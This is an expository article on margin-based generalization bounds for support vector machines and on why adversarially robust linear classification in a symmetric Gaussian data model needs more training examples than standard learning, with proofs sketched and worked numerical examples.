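# Margin-Based Generalization Bounds and the Sample Cost of Adversarial Robustness in Gaussian Data Models

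## Margins, sample complexity and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. In supervised learning, a program builds the rule from labelled examples, and much of the theory concerns how many examples it needs before the rule also works on new inputs. Margin-based generalization bounds are one way to estimate this number, based on how large the data points are and how wide a gap separates the two classes.

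An adversarially robust classifier must give the right label even after someone has altered the input slightly to fool it. Many accurate classifiers fail this test. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) list failures in image classification, question answering and voice recognition, some with alterations that a person cannot see. They proved that robustness can require more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, and remarked that the usual margin bounds would not have revealed this.

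### Classifiers, errors and sample complexity

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and d is called the dimension. There are two classes, and the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate. It computes the inner product ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where the result is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. Many authors add a constant so that the boundary need not pass through the origin, but this is unnecessary for data that are symmetric about the origin. The score is the inner product multiplied by the true label, y⟨w,x⟩. A positive score means a correct answer, and a score of zero counts here as a mistake.

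Examples are pairs (x, y) drawn from a probability distribution, called the population, that the learner does not know. The learner sees only the training set, which consists of n independent draws from the population. Quantities computed on the training set are called "empirical".

The standard error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw x from the population. For the robust error, an adversary may replace x by any point x′ in a set of allowed perturbations around x, and the error is the probability that the classifier mislabels at least one of those points. Since the adversary may also leave x unchanged, the robust error is never below the standard error. When the classes are equally likely, a classifier that always outputs +1 has both errors equal to 1/2, so a classifier with either error near 1/2 does little better on that measure than one that ignores its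 input.

Sample complexity is the smallest number n of training examples with which a learning method reaches a stated error. Because the training set is random, the definition must say how to treat unlucky draws. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, require success only with high probability, since a learner might draw the same point repeatedly. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, average the error over training sets, which gives a single number to compare. Under either definition, the robust sample complexity is at least as large as the standard one for the same target error, but determining how much larger takes more work.

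The answer usually depends on the dimension, and theorists state it in growth notation, which drops constant factors. A quantity is O(√d) if, for all large d, it is at most some constant times √d. It is Ω(√d) if it is at least some positive constant times √d, and Θ(√d) if both hold. For example, 3√d + 10 is Θ(√d). It is also O(d), but that bound is loose because d grows much faster than √d. Upper bounds in learning theory are often loose in this way.

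### Lengths and margins

How much the adversary can do depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. Three measures of length, or norms, matter here:

- The l2 norm, ‖w‖₂, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates.
- The l1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.
- The l-infinity norm, ‖w‖∞, is the largest absolute value among them.

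The vector (2, −1, 2) has l2 norm 3, l1 norm 5 and l-infinity norm 2.

Work on images mostly uses the l-infinity norm. An adversary limited to ε in this norm may change every pixel, but none by more than ε, so for small ε the picture looks the same to a person. The change can still be large in the l2 (Euclidean) norm. If all d coordinates move by ε, its l2 norm is ε√d, which is 10 for 10,000 pixels and ε = 0.1.

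The margin, by contrast, is measured in Euclidean distance. The shortest path from a point x to the decision boundary runs along w and has length |⟨w,x⟩| / ‖w‖₂. If a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, its margin γ on the training set is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Many boundaries may separate the same training set, and some pass very close to an example. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a boundary with a large margin still separates the training set after a slight perturbation of each point.

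The hard-margin support vector machine picks the separating boundary with the largest margin, and its output is called the max-margin classifier. It can be found by minimizing ‖w‖₂ subject to every training example having a score of at least 1. This is equivalent to maximizing the margin because rescaling w does not move the boundary, so the smallest score can be fixed at 1, and the margin then equals 1/‖w‖₂. "Hard" means that no violations are allowed, so a solution exists only when some linear classifier gets the whole training set right. The "support vectors" are the training points closest to the boundary, and the solution is a weighted sum of them.

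A margin means little without the scale of the data, because multiplying all the data by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without changing the learning problem. The margin theorems therefore use the margin ratio ρ/γ, where γ is the margin and the data norm ρ is a bound on the l2 length of the data points. The number of examples they require grows with the square of this ratio.

### The effect of an l-infinity perturbation on a linear classifier

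For linear classifiers one can work out the adversary's best move exactly. Suppose the adversary adds a vector δ to x, with no coordinate of δ larger than ε in absolute value. The new score is

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ + (y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_d δ_d).

Each term in the bracket involves one coordinate of δ, so the adversary can treat the coordinates separately. The most damaging choice for coordinate i is to move it by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the score: δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ). That costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|. Summed over all coordinates the loss is ε‖w‖₁, and no allowed perturbation can do more harm. A linear classifier is therefore robust at x exactly when

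y⟨w,x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

Schmidt and colleagues use this condition in one of their proofs, and it extends to other norms. For any norm that limits the perturbation, the dual norm of w determines how much the perturbation can reduce y⟨w,x⟩. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest inner product, in absolute value, that w can have with a vector of norm at most 1. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, so against an adversary with a Euclidean budget ε the condition becomes y⟨w,x⟩ > ε‖w‖₂.

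Consider a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and the point x = (1, −2, 1) with label +1. The score is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Since ‖w‖₁ = 5, an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can lower the score by up to 5ε. With ε = 1, the worst perturbed point is (0, −1, 0), which has score 1 and is still classified correctly. With ε = 1.5, the worst point is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which has score −1.5 and is misclassified. The worst-case score reaches zero at ε = 6/5 = 1.2.

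The classifier v = (0, −3, 0) depends only on the second coordinate. For the same point, the score is again 6 and the l2 norm is again 3, so the point is at Euclidean distance 2 from both classifiers' boundaries. But ‖v‖₁ is only 3, so v withstands l-infinity perturbations of any size below 6/3 = 2.

| Weight vector | Score at x | Euclidean distance to boundary | Smallest l-infinity change that reaches the boundary |
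|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (0, −3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two right-hand columns give the score divided by ‖w‖₂ and by ‖w‖₁. These are the exact robustness radii for linear classifiers, which *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also derives. The margin is therefore the robustness radius against a Euclidean adversary. The two radii cannot differ by much in three dimensions, but the gap can be large in high dimension. If all d weights have the same absolute value, then ‖w‖₁ = √d · ‖w‖₂, so the l-infinity radius is smaller than the Euclidean one by a factor of √d, which is 100 when d = 10,000.

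Over the whole population, the condition makes the robust error of a linear classifier equal to the probability that the score y⟨w,x⟩ is at most ε‖w‖₁. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2012) defines the margin error as the probability that the score is at most γ, for weight vectors of l2 length at most 1. The robust error is therefore a margin error whose threshold depends on w. Despite this similarity, the kind of guarantee that margin bounds provide makes them problematic for determining how many samples robustness requires.

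### Upper bounds, lower bounds and gaps

An upper bound on sample complexity guarantees that a certain number of examples is enough to reach a target error. To prove one, it is enough to show that a single method reaches that error with that many examples. A lower bound shows that every possible method needs at least a certain number. It cannot concern just one fixed distribution, because a method could ignore its training data and always output the best classifier for that distribution. Lower bounds therefore involve a family of distributions, and the learner does not know which one generated the data. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, draw the centre of their Gaussian classes at random, and their bound then holds for any algorithm and any type of classifier.

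Suppose one theorem guarantees standard learning from 100 examples and another guarantees robust learning from 10,000. These guarantees do not show that robust learning needs a hundred times as much data, because 100 examples might be enough for it too, even if nobody has proved it.

The usual worst-case theory measures a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way (d for linear classifiers through the origin). In the worst case, standard learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. The best general upper bound for robust learning, from 2019, was exponential in the VC dimension until Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced it to linear. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently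 proved the same result and extended it to data that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. Their method takes a vote among many classifiers, each trained to be robust on a random part of the data. The exponential gap between robust and standard learning was therefore a limitation of the earlier proofs, and in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than standard learning, up to a constant factor.

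This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the distributions on which standard learning already needs many samples, and there the adversary adds little to the number required. Their result concerns particular distributions on which standard learning needs few samples. The claim that robust learning can need far more data holds for distributions of that kind, but not for learning in general.

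Proving such a gap requires an upper bound for the easier task and a larger lower bound for the harder one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this for data whose Euclidean margin is wide relative to their spread, and on which some linear classifier makes no robust errors. On every such distribution, the max-margin classifier has an expected standard error of O(1/n). But for every learning method and every n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the method's expected robust error is Ω(d/n). A fixed number of examples is therefore enough to reach 1% standard error, while the number needed to reach 1% robust error must grow in proportion to the dimension.

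The argument works only if the upper bound for standard learning is reasonably sharp. If the best available bound is as large as the lower bound for robust learning, comparing the two cannot show a gap even when one exists. Upper bounds are often much too large for the data at hand. Sabato and colleagues stress that even a "tight" upper bound is tight only in the sense that some distribution in its scope needs that many examples. For instance, data with a very large norm can be far easier to learn than a norm-based margin bound suggests if they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

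Robust learning can require far more examples than standard learning, even on data as simple as two Gaussian clouds. The usual margin bounds don't show this gap because, on the same data, they already call for many examples when there is no adversary. Why do they overestimate the number needed for standard learning, and what would better measure how many more examples robustness requires?

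## How norm and margin bounds for support vector machines work

Schmidt and colleagues measure their results against one standard bound, by which the standard error of the hard-margin support vector machine is of order √((ρ/γ)²/n). They take it from *Understanding Machine Learning*, where the full statement runs as follows. Suppose that some weight vector of length 1 gives every point in the population a score of at least γ, and that no point is longer than ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set, the max-margin classifier has a standard error of at most

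2(ρ/γ)/√n + √(2 ln(2/p)/n).

The term with p allows for unlucky training sets. For a margin ratio of 10 and p = 0.05, the whole bound is about 22.7/√n. It is vacuous (100% or more) up to about 516 examples, falls to 10% at about 52,000 and reaches 1% at about 5.2 million.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound. We can see why from the proof, as well as what other information about the data the bound leaves out.

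### The proof: how well can a linear function fit random signs?

A learner chooses its weight vector using the training set, so good performance on that set is weak evidence by itself of good performance on the population. The standard solution is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and population performance for every classifier in a class at once. The bound therefore holds for whichever classifier the learner picks from that class.

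Dividing the weight vector from the theorem by γ gives a vector of length 1/γ that scores at least 1 on every example. The support vector machine returns the shortest vector that scores at least 1 on every training example, so we only need to consider the class of weight vectors of length at most B = 1/γ.

The proof also needs a measure of error that depends on the length of w. It uses the ramp loss instead of the mistake count, because rescaling w leaves every label unchanged. The ramp loss equals 1 for scores of 0 or less and 0 for scores of 1 or more, and falls linearly in between. It is never below the mistake count, so its population average is at least the standard error. The max-margin classifier has zero ramp loss on the training set, so its standard error is at most the largest gap, over the whole class, between the population and training averages of the ramp loss.

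To bound that gap, imagine another training set of n examples drawn in the same way, and use its average loss in place of the population's. Exchanging the i-th examples of the two sets does not change any probabilities, so a fair coin may decide, for each i, whether to exchange them. The coin flips turn the difference between the two averages into a sum with random signs σᵢ = ±1. The expected gap is then at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can match pure noise. Since the ramp loss never changes faster than the score, the scores can stand in for the losses, and the quantity to bound is

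(1/n) · E max over w of (σ₁⟨w,x₁⟩ + … + σₙ⟨w,xₙ⟩),

where E is the average over the random signs. The sum in brackets equals ⟨w,s⟩ with s = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, gives

⟨w,s⟩ ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖s‖₂ ≤ B‖s‖₂.

This inequality replaces a quantity that depends on the direction of w relative to the data with one that depends on the data only through the length of s. It is tight for the class as a whole, because the class contains a vector of length B that points along s, and for that vector both sides are equal. But s is a random combination of the examples that ignores their labels, and there is no reason to expect a support vector machine's w to point along it. The bound still has to cover that vector because it covers the whole class.

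The squared length ‖s‖₂² is the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖₂² plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ,xⱼ⟩, which average to zero. The average of ‖s‖₂² is therefore at most nρ², and the average of ‖s‖₂ is at most ρ√n. This bound ignores the angles between the data points, because the angles appear only in the cross terms. A training set of n copies of one point gets the same bound as n mutually perpendicular points of the same length, although the copies pose a much simpler problem.

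The Rademacher complexity is thus at most Bρ/√n. Setting B = 1/γ and doubling this bound gives the main term of the theorem. The term with p comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most order 1/n, so the gap is rarely far from its average. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the same argument with a slightly different loss and obtains the same complexity term.

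Since nobody knows the population margin, *Understanding Machine Learning* also proves a version that needs only the margin on the training set. It applies the argument to weight vectors of length at most 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divides the failure probability p among these classes. This adds a factor of 2 to the main term of the bound and introduces a very slowly growing logarithm.

### Slow and fast rates

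When a bound falls as 1/√n, reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples. For separable data, such a bound is looser than necessary. A fixed classifier with standard error η classifies n fresh examples all correctly with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, or about e^(−ηn), so a perfect record on n examples is evidence that the error is of order 1/n. By contrast, an observed error rate of, say, 20% fluctuates around the true rate by an amount of order 1/√n. The proof above does not use this difference.

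The faster rate has a short proof using the perceptron, an older algorithm for linear classifiers. The perceptron starts from w = 0, goes through the examples one at a time, and adds yx to w whenever it misclassifies an example (x, y). Let w* be a vector of length 1 with margin γ.

- Each correction raises ⟨w,w*⟩ by at least γ.
- Each correction raises ‖w‖₂² by at most ρ². The new squared length is ‖w‖₂² + 2y⟨w,x⟩ + ‖x‖₂², and the middle term is not positive when the algorithm has made a mistake.

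After M mistakes, Mγ ≤ ⟨w,w*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ ρ√M, so M ≤ (ρ/γ)². During one pass over n examples, each successive classifier is tested on an example it has not been trained on. The expected errors of the n classifiers therefore sum to at most (ρ/γ)², and a classifier picked at random from the run has an expected standard error of at most (ρ/γ)²/n. The step ⟨w,w*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖₂ again uses Cauchy-Schwarz, and the data again enter the bound only through their length and the margin.

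The max-margin classifier achieves the same rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this result as their benchmark for standard learning and credit it to a 1998 book by Vladimir Vapnik. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, trace it back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. These early versions bound the expected error. In 1999 Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved a high-probability bound of order ((ρ/γ)² ln² n + ln(1/p))/n for every linear classifier with margin γ on the whole training set.

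Reaching a standard error of η takes on the order of (ρ/γ)²/η² examples at the slow rate and (ρ/γ)²/η at the fast rate. Both grow with the square of the margin ratio ρ/γ, so the fast rate weakens the dependence on η but not on the ratio.

### Data that no hyperplane separates

Two overlapping Gaussian classes have no positive population margin, because some points always fall on the wrong side. For such data, theorists fix a margin γ and count violations. For a weight vector of length 1, the margin loss L is the fraction of training examples with a score of at most γ. Bartlett and Mendelson showed in 2002 that, with high probability, the standard error is at most

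L + O(√(((ρ/γ)² + ln(1/p))/n)).

The derivation is almost the same, except that the ramp now falls from 1 to 0 between the scores 0 and γ. Its slope is therefore 1/γ, which replaces B.

A larger margin γ can give a tighter bound even if some training examples fall short of it. For example, suppose that ρ = 1 and n = 40,000, that every training example has a score above 0.05, and that 4% have scores of at most 0.1. Without the confidence term, the bound is 2/(0.05 · 200) = 20% with γ = 0.05 and 4% + 10% = 14% with γ = 0.1.

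The soft-margin support vector machine makes a similar trade-off during training. It minimizes ‖w‖₂² plus a penalty for each example, proportional to how far its score falls short of 1. This penalty, called the hinge loss, overstates the error more than the ramp loss does because it keeps growing for badly misclassified points. Training uses it because it is convex and can be minimized efficiently, whereas minimizing the ramp loss is computationally intractable.

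### Two decades of removing logarithms

The rate jumps from 1/n in the hard-margin bound to 1/√n in the soft-margin bound as soon as a single example violates the margin. In 2003 McAllester proved a bound that interpolates between the two by multiplying the square-root term by L, though it kept a separate term of order √(ln n/n). Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed that extra term. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, then found the exact form of the remaining logarithms. The table uses K for (ρ/γ)² and omits constants and confidence terms.

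| Bound | Every training example has margin γ | A fraction L does not: amount added to L |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | K ln² n / n | √(K ln² n / n) |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002 | √(K/n) | √(K/n) |
| McAllester, 2003 | K ln n / n + √(ln n / n) | K ln n / n + √(L K ln n / n) + √(ln n / n) |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | K ln n / n | K ln n / n + √(L K ln n / n) |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | K ln(en/K) / n | K ln(en/K) / n + √(L K ln(e/L) / n) |

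In the proof by Grønlund and colleagues, the squared margin ratio K acts as an effective dimension. They randomly project the data and the weight vector into k dimensions, which roughly preserves inner products by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. If k is of order K ln n, nearly all scores change by less than γ/2, so a point with margin γ usually stays on the correct side. They then round the projected weights to a grid. This leaves only about e^(ck) different classifiers, for some constant c, so it is enough to prove a bound for each one separately. The argument therefore depends on K ln n dimensions instead of d. Larsen and Schalburg can use a smaller k because they show that the mistakes introduced by rounding largely cancel between the population and the training set.

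All the bounds in the table hold for every large-margin classifier at once. A bound for the max-margin classifier alone does not need the logarithm. Hanneke and Kontorovich announced such a bound in 2020. *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026), the most recent result, gives a new proof with an explicit constant. It shows that with probability at least 1 − p, the standard error is at most 648(K + ln(1/p))/n, where K is computed from the longest training example and the margin on the training set.

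Hanneke and Kontorovich's argument avoids uniform convergence. They draw n + ℓ examples, hold out ℓ of them, and train on the rest. If the classifier's error is large, it will quite often get all ℓ held-out examples wrong. They count the sets of ℓ examples for which this can happen, considering only points whose norm is at most the largest in the training set, and find at most e^(8K+2ℓ) of them. When n is much larger than K, this is a tiny share of all possible sets of ℓ examples. Every possible set was equally likely to be held out, so a large error is improbable.

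The constant matters at realistic sample sizes. With K = 100 and p = 0.05, the 2026 bound falls to 1% at about 6.7 million examples, while the slow textbook bound does so at 5.2 million. The 2026 bound needs fewer examples only for target errors below about 0.8%. Its fast rate describes how the required number of examples grows as the target error shrinks, but neither bound realistically estimates how much data to collect.

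### What "tight" means

Upper bounds like these have matching lower bounds. Grønlund and colleagues prove that for given ρ and γ, and for n somewhat larger than K, there is a distribution for which, with constant probability over the training set, some linear classifier has margin γ on every training example and still has a standard error of order K ln n / n. They call the result "purely existential". The distribution is specially constructed, and the classifier need not be the one that a support vector machine returns.

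They also prove that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its error is at least of order K/n with probability at least 1/100, even though a classifier with good margins exists. This lower bound has no ln n factor, which is consistent with the bound that Hanneke and Kontorovich prove for the max-margin classifier. The distribution must have enough dimensions, however, because the known lower bound for separable data in d dimensions is of order min{d, K}/n.

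Two small examples, both with ρ = 1, γ = 0.01 and hence K = 10,000, show how much room this leaves.

**A hard distribution.** Let x be one of 10,000 equally likely coordinate vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A coin flip fixes each vector's label in advance. The weight vector with entries ±0.01 that match the labels has length 1 and gives every point a margin of 0.01, the largest possible for a vector of that length. A training example gives the label of one vector and no information about the others, so any method can only guess the labels of vectors it has not seen. Getting the expected error down to 1% takes about 39,000 examples.

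The following two-dimensional distribution is easy to learn. The signed example yx is (0.01, a) or (0.01, −a) with equal probability, where a ≈ 0.99995 makes the length exactly 1. The best weight vector is (1, 0), with margin 0.01. Once the training set contains both kinds of example, the max-margin classifier is (1, 0) and makes no errors. If the training set contains only one kind, the classifier gets the other kind wrong, so its error is 1/2. With n training examples, the expected error is 2^(−n), which is below 1% when n is at least 7.

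A margin bound is the same for both problems because ρ and γ are the same. It is tight for the hard distribution but thousands of times too large for the easy one.

A bound based on dimension would have helped in the easy example, where d is only 2. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves that the max-margin classifier also has a standard error of order at most (d + ln(1/p))/n on separable data. But a problem may be easy even when d and K are both large, and then neither bound shows that it is easy.

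### How the dimension comes back in

*Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) describes the guarantees for support vector machines as dimension-independent, and Schmidt and colleagues use the same word. The word is correct in that the formula does not contain d, and the theorems hold even in infinitely many dimensions. But ρ is a Euclidean length, so it grows as √d if every coordinate contributes a fixed amount.

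Suppose the first coordinate of x equals the label, and each of the other d − 1 coordinates is +1 or −1 at random. The weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) has margin γ = 1. No vector of length 1 has a larger margin, because putting weight on a noisy coordinate lowers the worst score. Every point has length ρ = √d, so (ρ/γ)² = d.

Shrinking each noisy coordinate to ±1/√(d − 1) keeps the total length of the noise at 1. The margin is still 1, but every point now has squared length 2.

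| Dimension d | (ρ/γ)² with noise ±1 in each coordinate | (ρ/γ)² with total noise of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

The same theorem is dimension-free for one data set and linear in the dimension for the other.

Using the margin on the training set does not avoid this. With few examples, that margin can be far larger than 1, because random noise helps separate a small sample. But the smallest score is at most the average score, so the training margin cannot exceed the length of the average signed example. The square of that length is 1 + (d − 1)/n on average. The ratio (ρ/γ)²/n is therefore at least roughly d/(n + d), which falls below one half only when n exceeds d.

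Text classification is a practical case in which the total length stays fixed. *Understanding Machine Learning* represents a short document by one coordinate per dictionary word, equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise. The squared length of x is then the number of distinct words in the document, whatever the size of the dictionary. If a few dozen weighted words are enough to recognize the topic, the squared margin ratio is below 10,000. English has more than 100,000 words, so the margin bound is much better here than one based on the dimension.

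In the example with noise of ±1, the support vector machine's actual error depends on d. When n is much smaller than d, the signed examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the max-margin weight vector is close to a multiple of their average. Its noisy coordinates are then about 1/√n times the size of the informative one. On a new point, d such coordinates add up to noise of size about √(d/n), which exceeds the signal until n is of order d.

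*Understanding Machine Learning* also proves a bound for classifiers with a small l1 norm on data with a small l-infinity norm, and this bound depends on the dimension d only through √(ln(2d)). In the example with noise of ±1, both norms equal 1 for every d, so the number of examples needed by a method that minimizes the l1 norm of w grows only as ln d. The large Euclidean margin ratio therefore reflects the difficulty of learning from this data with a support vector machine rather than the difficulty of the problem itself.

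The margin can also grow with the dimension if many coordinates carry some signal. In the Gaussian model, every coordinate carries both signal and noise, so ρ and γ both increase with d, and finding the required number of examples takes a direct calculation.

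## How many samples the Gaussian model needs

In the Gaussian model, a fair coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1. The input is x = yθ + σg, where θ is a vector the learner does not know and g consists of d independent standard normal numbers (mean 0, variance 1). The inputs form two round clouds of equal width, centred at θ and −θ. Schmidt and colleagues fix the length of θ at √d, the length of (1, …, 1), so only the noise level σ controls how much the clouds overlap. They set σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant, so the noise grows with the dimension.

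At this noise level, a single coordinate carries little information. If θ = (1, …, 1), d = 10,000 and c = 0.5, each coordinate of x has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and standard deviation 5. A classifier that used only one coordinate would be wrong 42% of the time, so a good classifier has to combine many coordinates.

### The standard error of a linear classifier

Rescaling a weight vector does not change its answers, so let w have length 1. The score of a fresh example is

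y⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w,θ⟩ + σy⟨w,g⟩.

The first term equals √d times the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between w and θ. The second term is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. This holds for every direction of w, because the clouds are round. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The classifier errs when the score is zero or negative, so

standard error = Φ(−(√d/σ) · alignment).

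A weight vector that points exactly along θ has alignment 1, and in the example with 10,000 dimensions its standard error is Φ(−20), which is less than 10^(−88). But an alignment of only 2.33σ/√d is enough for 1% error, since Φ(−2.33) is about 1%. With σ = 0.5·d^(1/4), the required alignment is 0.12 in 10,000 dimensions and 0.012 in 100 million. It shrinks because the distance between the clouds grows as √d, while the noise along any one direction grows only as d^(1/4).

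### Why one example is enough

The averaging classifier uses the mean of the signed training examples yx as its weight vector. Each signed example is θ plus noise, and averaging n of them divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. The weight vector is therefore θ + (σ/√n)g for a fresh standard normal vector g. Its signal part has squared length d and its noise part has squared length of about σ²d/n. In high dimension the two parts are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and

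squared alignment ≈ d / (d + σ²d/n) = n / (n + σ²).

With a single example, the alignment between the weight vector and θ is about 1/σ. For c = 0.5, this is 0.196 in 10,000 dimensions, which puts the weight vector 79 degrees away from θ. In 100 million dimensions the angle is almost 89 degrees. Yet an alignment of 1/σ gives a standard error of about Φ(−√d/σ²) = Φ(−1/c²), which does not depend on the dimension. For c = 0.5 this is Φ(−4), or 0.003%.

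The weight vector is almost entirely noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in a fresh example, so their products mostly cancel when summed over the d coordinates. The products that involve θ all add up in the same direction.

Theorem 4 of Schmidt and colleagues states that if θ has length √d and σ is at most c·d^(1/4) for a certain constant c, then with high probability the classifier built from one example has a standard error of at most 1%. For any target error β, their appendix gives the constant as 1/(5√ln(1/β)), which is about 0.093 for β = 1%. In high dimension, the error is approximately Φ(−1/c²), so any c up to about 0.65 works. Their proof uses simple tail bounds, so the noise level it allows is about seven times smaller.

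The one-example result depends on the two classes being mirror images. Their centres are θ and −θ, so multiplying an example from either class by its label gives an estimate of θ, and the best boundary is known to pass through the origin. A conference reviewer of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues found the theorem surprising at first glance and asked them to state that it needs this symmetry. If the same unknown vector were added to every input, an example from the positive class would give no information about where the negative class lies. The learner would need an example from each class, using their difference as the weight vector and their midpoint to place the boundary. At the same noise level, these two examples would be enough, so the standard sample complexity would still be a small constant.

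### The averaging classifier under attack

An l-infinity adversary with budget ε lowers the score of a linear classifier by exactly ε‖w‖₁. In the Gaussian model this shifts the mean of the score and leaves its spread alone. For w of length 1,

robust error = Φ(−(⟨w,θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁)/σ).

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive this formula for noise of any shape and for any norm, with the dual norm of w replacing ‖w‖₁.

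The l1 norm of a vector of length 1 is at most √d. The robust error is therefore at most

Φ(−(√d/σ) · (alignment − ε)),

and an alignment of ε + 2.33σ/√d guarantees a robust error of 1%. Without an adversary, the term 2.33σ/√d was the whole requirement, and it goes to zero as the dimension grows. The new term ε does not. A weight vector at 89 degrees to θ can be an excellent standard classifier, but this guarantee for ε = 1/4 requires an angle below about 75.5 degrees in any dimension.

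The bound ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d is close to tight here. When n is much smaller than σ², the averaging classifier's weights are mostly noise. The average absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d.

In 100 million dimensions with c = 0.5, a single training example gives these contributions to the score of a fresh input:

- the signal ⟨w,θ⟩ contributes 200,
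- random noise contributes ±50,
- an adversary with ε = 1/4 can subtract about 2,000.

Random noise has little effect on the score because its contributions from different coordinates mostly cancel, whereas the adversary's 100 million small changes all push the score in the same direction.

To find the number of examples, set the squared alignment n/(n + σ²) equal to ε². This gives n = ε²σ²/(1 − ε²), which is of order ε²√d when σ = c·d^(1/4). Theorem 5 of Schmidt and colleagues covers two ranges of ε. Suppose that θ has length √d and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). With high probability, the averaging classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% if

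- n ≥ 1 and ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4, or
- n ≥ c₂ε²√d and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

A single example's alignment is about 1/σ, which is of order d^(−1/4), so a classifier trained on one example can withstand perturbations up to that order. The theorem's limit is ε = 0.025 in 10,000 dimensions and 0.0025 in 100 million. For a fixed ε, one example eventually stops being enough as the dimension grows.

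The appendix of Schmidt and colleagues gives explicit constants, σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and c₂ = 64, which are very conservative. For ε = 1/4, the theorem gives a sample size of 4√d, or 400 examples in 10,000 dimensions. But the alignment formula shows that at a noise level of d^(1/4)/32, one example is enough for 1% robust error for every θ of length √d until the dimension exceeds about 200 million. The theorem is correct about how the number of examples grows with d and ε, but it greatly overstates how many are needed.

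### A numerical example

The following figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from any of the papers. They use θ = (1, …, 1), σ = 0.5·d^(1/4) and ε = 1/4.

Each coordinate of the averaging weight vector is 1 + sg, with s = σ/√n and g standard normal. Let m(s) be the average absolute value of 1 + sg, which is

m(s) = s√(2/π)·e^(−1/(2s²)) + 1 − 2Φ(−1/s).

In high dimension the l1 norm of the weight vector is close to d·m(s) and its l2 norm is close to √d·√(1 + s²). Substituting these into the formula for the robust error gives

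robust error ≈ Φ(−(√d/σ) · (1 − ε·m(s)) / √(1 + s²)).

For instance, with d = 10,000 and three examples, s is 2.89 and m(s) is 2.44. The fraction is then (1 − 0.61)/3.06 = 0.128. Multiplying it by √d/σ = 20 gives 2.55, so the robust error is Φ(−2.55), or about 0.5%. With two examples, the robust error is 7.3%.

| Dimension d | Noise σ | Standard error from one example | Robust error from one example | Examples needed for 1% robust error |
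|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0044% | 53% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 0.0033% | over 99.9% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 0.0032% | over 99.9% | 117 |

In the last two rows, a classifier that is wrong on about one ordinary input in 30,000 is wrong on almost every input after an attack. A classifier that always outputs +1 would have a lower robust error, 50%.

The figures are typical values, and those in the first row vary most with the random draw of training data. With one training example in 10,000 dimensions, the standard error is usually between about 0.002% and 0.01%.

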